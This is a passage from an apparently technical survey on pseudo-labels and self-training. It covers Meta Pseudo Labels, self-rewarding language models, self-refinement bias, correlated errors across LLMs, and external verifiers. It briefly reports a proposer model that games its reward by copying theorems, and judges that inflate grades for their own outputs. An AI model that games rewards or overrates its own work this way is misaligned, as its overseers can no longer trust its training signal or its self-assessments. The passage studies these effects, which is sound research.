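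Joint training may also raise the correlation, since all the models learn the same labels. Yuan and colleagues show a problem on which the trained models converged on the correct answer, but they would converge on a wrong label in the same way. He and colleagues therefore put this method and Co-rewarding in the same class as ordinary majority voting, since all three assume that agreement is a sign of correctness.

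### How independent different language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

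Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement on errors was 2.2 points higher for models from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Choosing models from different developers therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, and errors may become more similar as models improve.

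Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts even models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to one particular wrong answer. The cause makes little difference for training, because a shared wrong answer wins the vote either way.

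Such errors can also come with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to do so consistently across repeated samples. The sample is small, but the result suggests that weighting votes by self-consistency won't remove shared errors.

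A larger vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right at least 98% of the time.

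These measurements come from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers. Models probably give the same wrong answer less often on open-ended mathematics problems. But a misconception that several models share can affect many prompts at once, and the resulting errors may not cancel within a batch.

A less accurate partner can therefore be the better choice. In the two-class example, a partner that is wrong on 20% of the examples, including half of those the first labeller gets wrong, gives agreed labels that are 88% accurate. A partner that is wrong on 30% but makes independent errors raises this to 90%, though the two labellers agree on only 62% of the examples instead of 80%.

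## Teachers that learn from the student's performance

In co-training and most teacher-student methods, the labeller gets no feedback on whether its labels were good. A fixed teacher that labels a group of deer "horse" repeats the mistake for the whole round, and an averaged teacher changes only as the student's weights change. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) trains the student on the teacher's labels, then uses the student's performance on gold-labeled pictures to update the teacher.

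### The algorithm

The teacher and the student usually have the same design but separate weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. The teacher computes class probabilities for a batch of unlabeled pictures, and the program draws a hard pseudo-label for each picture at random from these probabilities.
2. The student takes one gradient step on the pseudo-labels.
3. The program measures how the student's new weights do on a batch of gold-labeled pictures.
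4. If the student's step helped on that batch, the teacher's update makes the drawn labels more likely. If it hurt, the update makes them less likely.

The labels are drawn at random, so a class with a probability of 0.40 becomes the label 40% of the time, and the student sometimes trains on classes other than the teacher's top guess. The student never trains on gold labels in this loop, though Pham and colleagues fine-tune it on them briefly at the end.

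### The teacher's gradient

The goal is a teacher whose labels produce a student with a low loss on gold-labeled data. This is an optimization problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\ L_{\text{gold}}\bigl(\theta_S^\star(\theta_T)\bigr), \qquad \theta_S^\star(\theta_T) = \arg\min_{\theta_S} L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

The inner problem is a whole training run, so an exact gradient would have to pass through every step the student takes. Pham and colleagues replace the run with a single step from the student's current weights. For an unlabeled picture with drawn label $\hat y$, that step is

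$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \eta_S\, g(\hat y)$$

where $g(\hat y)$ is the gradient of the student's cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-label. If the teacher gives class $c$ the probability $T_c$, the student's average weights after the step are $\theta_S - \eta_S\sum_c T_c\, g(c)$. Only the $T_c$ depend on the teacher's weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_T} L_{\text{gold}} = -\eta_S \sum_c \bigl(g_{\text{gold}}^\top g(c)\bigr)\, \nabla_{\theta_T} T_c$$

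Here $g_{\text{gold}}$ is the gradient of the student's gold-label loss after the step. Since $\nabla T_c = T_c \nabla \log T_c$, the sum is an average over labels drawn from the teacher, and the one label actually drawn provides an estimate of it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_T} L_{\text{gold}} \approx h\,\nabla_{\theta_T}\bigl(-\log T_{\hat y}\bigr), \qquad h = \eta_S\, g_{\text{gold}}^\top g(\hat y)$$

The second factor is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for training the teacher on its own label. If $h$ were always 1, the update would be plain self-training. The factor $h$ is positive when training on the pseudo-label and training on the gold labels move the student's parameters in similar directions, and negative when the directions are opposed. For small steps, $h$ is roughly how much the student's step lowered the gold-label loss.

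### One step with numbers

Suppose the student uses only two features of a picture, with one weight for each. Both weights start at zero, so it initially gives "horse" a probability of 0.50 for every picture. An unlabeled deer has features (1, 1) and a gold-labeled deer has (1, 0). The teacher gives "horse" a probability of 0.60 for the unlabeled deer, and both learning rates are 1.

If the draw is "horse", the pseudo-label gradient is $(0.5-1)\times(1,1) = (-0.5,-0.5)$ and the student's weights become (0.5, 0.5). The student's probability of "horse" on the gold-labeled deer rises to 0.62, and the gradient there is (0.62, 0). So $h = 0.62 \times (-0.5) = -0.31$. The teacher's update lowers the lead of "horse" over "deer" by $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.31 = 0.25$, which brings the teacher's probability of "horse" down to 0.54.

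| Drawn label | Gold-labeled picture | Student's loss on it | $h$ | Teacher's "horse" afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Deer | 0.69 → 0.97 | −0.31 | 0.54 |
| Deer | Deer | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Horse | Horse with the same features | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

When the gold-labeled picture is a deer, the feedback moves the teacher toward the right answer whichever label was drawn. In the last row, the gold-labeled picture is instead a horse with the same features, perhaps because both animals stand on grass. The wrong label now helps the student on that picture, so the feedback reinforces it. The feedback rewards labels that help the student on the gold-labeled batch, even when those labels are wrong.

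For this student, $h$ equals the error on the gold-labeled picture times the error on the pseudo-label times the overlap between the two pictures' features. The overlap is the same quantity $K$ that determines how a wrong label on one picture spreads to another. If $K$ is zero, the feedback is also zero and the teacher's mistake doesn't change.

Pham and colleagues found that the dot product of the two gradients ranged over about ±50,000, so they used the cosine between the gradients instead. This keeps the sign of $h$ and stabilizes training, but the update is no longer the exact gradient of the objective. They also subtracted a running average of $h$, which helped only slightly.

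### What the experiments found

Pham and colleagues first tested Meta Pseudo Labels on 2,000 points in two crescents, with three gold labels in each crescent. In their typical example, a network trained on the six gold labels fits them, but its decision boundary cuts through both crescents. A second network trained on the first one's pseudo-labels misclassifies half of the points, including a few of the gold-labeled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels separates the crescents. Pham and colleagues report that it had a much higher success rate over several random datasets, but they give no counts.

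On photographs, they also train the teacher on gold labels and with Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), a consistency method that uses heavily distorted copies. They compare the result with UDA alone and with a network that has all the gold labels:

| Dataset and gold labels | UDA alone | Meta Pseudo Labels | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 94.5% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| House numbers, 1,000 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
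| ImageNet, 10% | 68.1% | 73.9% | 76.9% |

The largest experiment used all of ImageNet's gold labels and 130 million unlabeled pictures. The model's first choice was right 90.2% of the time (its top-1 accuracy), compared with a previous record of 88.6%. On ImageNet-ReaL, which uses revised labels, its lead over the previous best was smaller, at 91.0% against 90.7%.

### How much of the gain is feedback

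The record reflects other changes as well as the feedback. The same network had 85.5% accuracy without extra pictures and 88.4% with Noisy Student, which used the same 130 million pictures and fixed teachers. The remaining 1.8 points come from the feedback and everything else that changed, including the UDA teacher, a slightly higher picture resolution and a different final fine-tuning. A network with 390 million parameters instead of 480 million still reached 90.0%, so network size doesn't explain the gain.

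The comparison with UDA has a similar problem. UDA alone trains one network, whereas Meta Pseudo Labels also trains a student on the teacher's labels, and a student can beat its teacher even when the teacher gets no feedback.

A cheaper version of the method allows a much fairer test. A large teacher labels all the pictures in advance, and a small network then adjusts these labels according to the student's performance. Pham and colleagues say that this adjustment is the only difference from their Noisy Student runs:

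| Dataset | Gold labels only | Fixed teacher | Teacher with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| House numbers | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet | 84.5% | 85.8% | 86.9% |

On ImageNet, pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher added 1.3 points, and feedback added another 1.1. On house numbers, the effect of feedback was no larger than the variation between runs. Pham and colleagues suggest that feedback matters more when the unlabeled pictures fit the task poorly, as many of those used for ImageNet did.

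The gain from Meta Pseudo Labels also depends on the teacher's other training. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 gold labels, adding the method raised accuracy by 0.3 points when the teacher was also trained with ordinary pseudo-labels, by 0.6 with mixup, and by 2.0 with heavily distorted images.

The method helps partly by regularizing the student with softer, changing targets, not only by correcting labels on new pictures. When Pham and colleagues used the gold-labeled pictures as the "unlabeled" set, it still raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.2% to 91.9% on house numbers. They also observe that the student often disagrees with the teacher's labels during training, and argue that this prevents both networks from settling too early. But a student can't always match labels that are drawn at random, so some of this disagreement is weak evidence about confirmation bias.

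### Limits of the feedback

All the outside information in the feedback comes from the gold-labeled set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training uses each of the 4,000 gold labels about 32,000 times, over a million steps with batches of 128. The student doesn't train on them directly, which Pham and colleagues say reduces overfitting. But the teacher does, and it can also learn to produce pseudo-labels that help the student only on those images. If the gold-labeled deer all stand in forests, the feedback does little to correct a teacher that mislabels deer on beaches.

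The feedback is also short-term, because it measures only one student step in a run of up to a million. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied learning rates chosen by their short-term results. Even when they looked 100 steps ahead, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude, because small steps give better results in the short run. By analogy, one-step feedback should undervalue a label that helps only after the student has learned something else. Their experiments didn't involve pseudo-labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

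Meta Pseudo Labels has to keep two networks in memory and train both. Its record-setting ImageNet model took 11 days to train on 2,048 processor cores. *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) saves memory by using one network as both teacher and student. It first updates the network on its own pseudo-labels, then updates it again according to how the first update changed its performance on gold-labeled examples. The teacher and student are no longer separate, but the gold labels still provide a check that doesn't depend on the network's own predictions.

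### Rewarding language models for what a learner gains

In language models, the same idea usually applies to training material instead of class labels. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which rewards a model for writing training text that improves its own performance. *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards one model, the Coach, for writing mathematics problems that improve another, the Player. *GASP* (2026) describes a similar method, SOAR, which rewards a teacher for its student's gains on hard real problems. Instead of doing trial training runs, *CompassPlay* (2026) compares gradients, much as Meta Pseudo Labels does.

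| System | Source of the feedback | Gold labels in the feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Reference answers to questions and puzzles | Yes |
| CPMöbius | Answers to a mathematics competition, AMC | Yes |
| SOAR | Answers to hard real problems | Yes |
| CompassPlay, coding | Solutions to 32 mathematics problems | Yes |
| CompassPlay, theorem proving | The model's own proofs, after a program has checked them | No |

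SEAL's main task is to learn the facts in a passage. The model writes several lists of the passage's implications, and the program trains a separate copy on each list. Each copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. The program picks the list that improved the answers most and fine-tunes the original model to write such lists. After two rounds with 50 passages each, Zweiger and colleagues measured how well Qwen2.5-7B answered questions on new passages:

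| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With implications after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Comparing these results with those from implications the model wrote before SEAL training isolates the effect of the feedback, which added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 for 200 passages together. In a second task, a small Llama model chose how to alter the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but on only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable.

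SEAL takes a lot of compute, since testing one piece of training text takes 30 to 45 seconds. Learning new passages one after another also gradually made the model forget earlier ones. In addition, every passage needs questions with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is in its context. That would remove the need for reference answers from outside the model, but a model that misread the passage could then write a test that rewards the same misreading.

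CPMöbius uses gold labels in a more limited way. The Coach writes 16 problems, and the Player answers each one 16 times and trains on its own majority votes. Problems with less than 20% or more than 80% agreement are left out. The Coach's reward for problem $i$ is

$$R_i = a_i\,\Delta$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the Player's answers that match the majority and $\Delta$ is the change in its accuracy on AMC. If accuracy rises by one point, a problem with 75% agreement earns 0.0075 and one with 25% earns 0.0025, whichever of them caused the rise. A wrong majority answer still becomes the Player's label, and the AMC answers can only influence which problems the Coach writes next.

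Li and colleagues call the method "data-free", but the term leaves out the AMC answers and 4,000 problems used to prepare the Coach. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the Player, average accuracy on six tests was:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained Player | 23.3% |
| Full method | 28.8% |
| Coach never updated | 25.3% |
| No difficulty filter | 24.9% |
| Coach not prepared on the 4,000 problems | 23.7% |

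Updating the Coach added 3.5 points, about half of which came from one test, Minerva. Without the preparation, almost all of the gain disappeared. Li and colleagues also replaced AMC with two other tests as the source of feedback. Average accuracy rose in all four runs, but in two of them the Player got worse on the test that supplied the Coach's reward. The improvement therefore can't come simply from steering the Player toward that test.

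Measured improvement is also a coarse signal. *GASP* notes that it can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are very hard. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR, each round required 16 short training runs but produced only two to four different rewards for 256 problems. Twenty rounds took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for a full CompassPlay run, and ended with lower accuracy. This was a single run that differed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence about SOAR's compute use than about how well SOAR works.

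CompassPlay's reward is the cosine between the gradient from a proposed task and the gradient from reference solutions. In the coding experiment, this reward beat one based on difficulty alone by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. But computing the gradients takes time, and after 69 GPU-hours of training it led by only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

The theorem-proving experiment had no gold solutions. CompassPlay showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, then rewarded new theorems whose proofs gave a similar gradient. The easiest way to get a similar gradient is to repeat the theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. The proof checker couldn't prevent this, because a copied theorem still has a valid proof. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the copying rate below 0.5% from round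 60 on. With that change, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. Each reward was tested in only one run.

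## Language models that grade their own answers

Essays, summaries and advice don't end in a final answer, so majority voting doesn't work for them. The model can instead write several responses, grade each one and train on its own grades.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

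1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every response from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data. Only two rounds used self-graded pairs:

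| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model improved at grading as well as writing, though most of its grading skill came from people. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% without the grading examples. Those examples added 13.6 points, and self-training added another 3.0.

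The average response also more than doubled in length. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher quality ratings, so length may explain part of the gain. However, their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend. The model did not improve at mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

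### How an error gets a good grade

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of the round and $\beta$ is a constant. This is cross-entropy with a hard pseudo-label for which response is better. The loss ignores the size of the gap, so grades of 4.3 and 4.0 push the model as hard as grades of 5 and 1.

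Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest grades also selects for grading errors. Suppose a grade is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then, on average, half of the gap in grades between the two chosen responses is error. Errors that differ from prompt to prompt would largely cancel in training, but a judge that overrates long responses makes the same error on every prompt.

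The writer and the judge also share all their weights, so a misconception that leads the model to write a false claim will often lead it to grade that claim highly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. If the scaling constant is 1 and each round is fitted perfectly, every round squares the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. A response that starts out twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. The judge adds no new information in this case, so training only sharpens the model's existing distribution. A judge that answers a separate grading prompt can do better, because spotting a flaw may be easier than avoiding it.

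Models may also favor a text because they wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked which was better and which was their own. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the other two models' recognition accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognize them. When the researchers swapped the labels identifying which model wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference on one set of articles but not on the other.

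Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. They had no human quality ratings, so a model's own summary may sometimes have been better. But in some cases two models each preferred their own summary, and they can't both have been right.

In self-rewarding training, all four candidates come from the same model, so if this bias raises every grade equally, the ranking stays the same. The bias does harm if the judge favors the candidate most typical of the model, because training then narrows the output toward that style.

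### Revising without outside feedback

A model can increasingly overrate its own answers over several rounds of self-grading, even when its weights stay fixed. In self-refinement, a model criticizes its response, rewrites it and keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher grade. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of this with six models and measured bias as the average of the model's grade minus the true grade. One person scored 50 translations from Yoruba per model, before and after refinement, on a 25-point scale. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations did not measurably improve.

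One Yoruba sentence describes mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 got this backward and scored its translation −11, as did the human grader. Two revisions later, its translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this version a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11. Refinement made the text more fluent. Xu and colleagues also found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

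Reasoning showed a similar weakness. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers twice and revise them if necessary. They compared this with a version in which gold labels stopped the revision once an answer was right:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped by gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
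| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could correct some wrong answers but couldn't reliably identify which answers were wrong. Because the common-sense test is multiple-choice, the gold labels also let a model keep guessing until it chose the right option.

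These models are now old, and newer ones can correct at least some errors unaided. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued writing. This is probably easier than correcting their own errors, because an inserted error need not be one the model was likely to make.

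### Newer models and the frozen judge

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, repeated self-rewarding training on newer models. They used questions that test whether a model answers safely, with GPT-5 as the outside judge. Three rounds of training raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but the share fell from 88.6% to 45.4% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The smaller model's agreement with GPT-5's verdicts also fell, from 71.8% to 44.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 84.8% to 91.1%.

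They then made Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts worse on purpose by flipping a share of the correct ones. With 5% flipped, the model still gained 0.3 points over three rounds. With 10% it lost 6.1 and with 15% it lost 13.3. In a control run, the first update was the same but the judge stayed frozen afterward:

| Correct verdicts flipped | Change in the first round | Further change, judge keeps changing | Further change, frozen judge |
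|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.5 points | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 80% | −29.5 points | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

At a rate of 15%, the wrong labels did almost no direct damage. Nearly all of the loss came from training that also changed the judge. This is unusually clear evidence that feedback turns a small error into a large one, although the control tested only one model on one task.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to weaken the link without freezing the judge. They estimated which weight changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halved that component of every update. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point. The method lowered the stronger models' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

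### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, propose three measures of what goes wrong when a model supplies its own rewards. Suppose the answers to two problems are chosen by vote, with ten rollouts each. On the first problem, the correct answer wins with eight votes. On the second, a wrong answer wins with six votes, the correct answer gets two, and two other answers get one each.

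| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \lvert r_i - r_i^\star\rvert$ | 0.40 |
| Coupling to the policy | $1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \lvert r_i - \tilde r_i\rvert$ | 1 |
| Tilt | $\frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$ | −0.67 |

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $r_i$ is the reward used in training, $r_i^\star$ is the gold reward, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward from the model's own votes alone. FN is the total missing reward on correct rollouts (two), FP is the total undeserved reward on wrong ones (six), and $p$ is the accuracy (10 of 20). The tilt is zero if errors occur at the same rate on correct and wrong rollouts, and a negative tilt means over-reward.

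With majority votes, the tilt is meaningful only over more than one problem. Tan and colleagues define it for a single problem, but on the second problem alone it would be 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08, which would indicate under-reward even though a wrong answer won the vote.

To separate the effects, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic with gold rewards and added errors of each kind. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. At a constant noise level, over-reward lowered final accuracy more than under-reward did.

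Tan and colleagues explain that under-reward weakens the push toward correct answers, whereas over-reward pushes the model toward wrong ones. Over-reward may also do more harm because it distinguishes correct from wrong rollouts less clearly when most rollouts are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts are correct and ten rewards are wrong. If all ten are over-rewards, all of the correct rollouts earn a reward, but so do half of the 20 wrong ones. If all ten are under-rewards, 87.5% of the correct rollouts earn a reward and none of the wrong ones do, which is a clearer signal. With only 30 correct rollouts, over-rewards leave the clearer signal, so over-reward should be the greater danger mainly for models that are usually right.

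Their method, RLER, trains two copies of the policy on different problems and pools their rollouts. The reward for a rollout with answer $j$ is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_j + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[j \text{ is the majority answer}]$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the answer's share of the pooled votes and $\alpha$ is the majority's share, adjusted for token probabilities. Ignoring that adjustment, a winner with 50% of the votes earns 0.75 and a runner-up with 30% earns 0.15, instead of 1 and 0. RLER also trains on fewer of the winner's rollouts when support for it is weak, and merges the two copies into one model at the end. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged six mathematics tests:

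| Source of the reward | Accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own grades | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Gold labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER scored 2.2 points above the best earlier label-free method and 1.4 points below gold labels; the headline figures of 6.2% and 3.6% are relative. It still lowered pass@8 slightly, so it too lost some correct answers that the untrained model could produce. Self-grading did worst by far, cutting accuracy almost in half. But RLER can't replace self-grading on open-ended tasks, because it also needs final answers that can be counted.

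### A judge that keeps its earlier verdicts

Verdicts can be counted even when responses can't. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use this to train a judge, which reads a question and two responses, writes a critique and outputs −1 if the first response is better or +1 if the second is. The pseudo-label in round $n$ combines the average of eight current verdicts with the average of the labels from earlier rounds:

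$$\hat y^{(n)} = \text{sign}\bigl(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{memory}}\bigr)$$

If the sum is zero, there is no label. A critique gets a small bonus if it resembles the others and its verdict matches the label.

This memory makes labels very hard to reverse. If all the earlier labels were +1, their average is 1, and even eight current verdicts of −1 only bring the sum to zero. A label can therefore reverse only after a unanimous vote against it, followed by another strong vote against it. In practice, the rule nearly freezes the original model's labels, including early mistakes.

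On five judging tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% without further training, 71.7% after majority-vote training, 72.5% after reinforcement learning on human labels and 73.5% with ConsistRM. Of ConsistRM's 1.8-point gain over majority voting, memory accounted for 0.5 points and the critique bonus for 1.3. These results cover only the judge, and a judge that scores well on fixed tests may still reward the particular mistakes of a model trained on its scores.

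### Labels chosen to fit together

The best case for doing without human labels comes from a method that looks for agreement across many examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. One can write this as

$$\sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}\bigr)$$

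Giving every example the same label would score well on this measure, much as answering 0 to every question wins every vote. ICM therefore also requires the labels to be logically consistent. For example, it can't label two solutions to the same problem correct if they reach different answers.

The paper reports that ICM matched or exceeded human supervision in realistic settings. In its largest test, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. A wrong label is less likely to survive in ICM than in self-grading, because it has to fit many other labels, not just the model's view of one response.

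But coherence can only bring out distinctions that the pretrained model already represents. If a company wants its assistant to follow an unusual house style, making the model's labels consistent will not reveal that style. A misconception common in the training text can also produce labels that are consistent but wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-training all optimize the same kind of coherence, at least approximately. It also proves that optimizing coherence improves a model when the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that generates the true data.

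## Checking answers with something outside the model

When one model supplies all the labels, they can agree and still share a mistake. If the model gets 418 for 17 × 24 in every rollout, a majority vote will select 418, and the model will probably grade that answer as correct too. A program that does the multiplication returns 408, regardless of the model's confidence.

A check is external if its errors don't depend on which answers the model considers probable. A test suite with a typo may still reject correct programs, but it rejects the same ones before and after the model trains, so the model's mistakes can't spread to it. Independence is a matter of degree. A second language model has its own weights, but Kim and colleagues found that it often chooses the same wrong answers as the first.

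### What a filter does to the labels

The simplest way to use a check is to train only on the answers that pass. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $t$ the rate at which the check accepts right answers and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and a check accepts 90% of its right answers. If the check also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, 92% of the accepted answers are right ($0.36/(0.36+0.03)$). If it accepts half of the wrong answers, only 55% of the accepted answers are right.

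Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by $t/f$, which is 18 for the first check and 1.8 for the second. A check that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the ratio unchanged. Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the first check accepted only 45% of the right answers, 86% of the accepted answers would still be right, though the model would have to generate nearly twice as many answers to fill the same training set.

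The average $f$ can hide a blind spot. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers contain a kind of error that the check always passes, and 50% contain errors that it passes only 5% of the time. The check still accepts 90% of the right answers. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly and the process repeats, its answers change as follows:

| Round | Right | Errors the check usually catches | Errors the check always passes |
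|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

Accuracy rises and then falls, as it does in majority-vote training, because the check accepts the undetected error slightly more often than a right answer. If it accepted every right answer, accuracy would level off at 80%. More filtering wouldn't raise it further, because the check never rejects the remaining errors.

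### From reference answers to proof checkers

Two earlier methods filtered a model's own solutions with reference answers. STaR, from 2022, has a language model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then fine-tunes it on the solutions that end in the right answer. When the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. ReST-EM, from 2023, samples many solutions per problem and keeps those that match the reference answer or pass a program's tests. Every round fine-tunes the original model, so errors from earlier rounds can carry over only through the solutions. Both methods have gold labels for the final answers, so only the reasoning is pseudo-labeled.

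Some tasks need no reference answer because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He et al. list several systems that rely on this. LADDER trains a model on integrals and tests each proposed answer numerically at sampled points. Absolute Zero (2025) generates its own coding tasks, gets the reference solutions by running programs and uses tests as its only reward. AlphaProof (2025) trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into a formal language, in which a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof within seconds. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) uses the outcomes of self-verification as rewards, so the check still comes from a language model.

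A pass means something different for each kind of check:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The final answer matches the reference | Whether the reasoning is valid and the reference is right |
| Program tests | The program gave the expected output on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Numerical test | Two expressions agree at the sampled points | Whether they agree elsewhere |
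| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means the same as the original problem |
| Language-model judge | The judge found no fault | Any fault that the judge misses |

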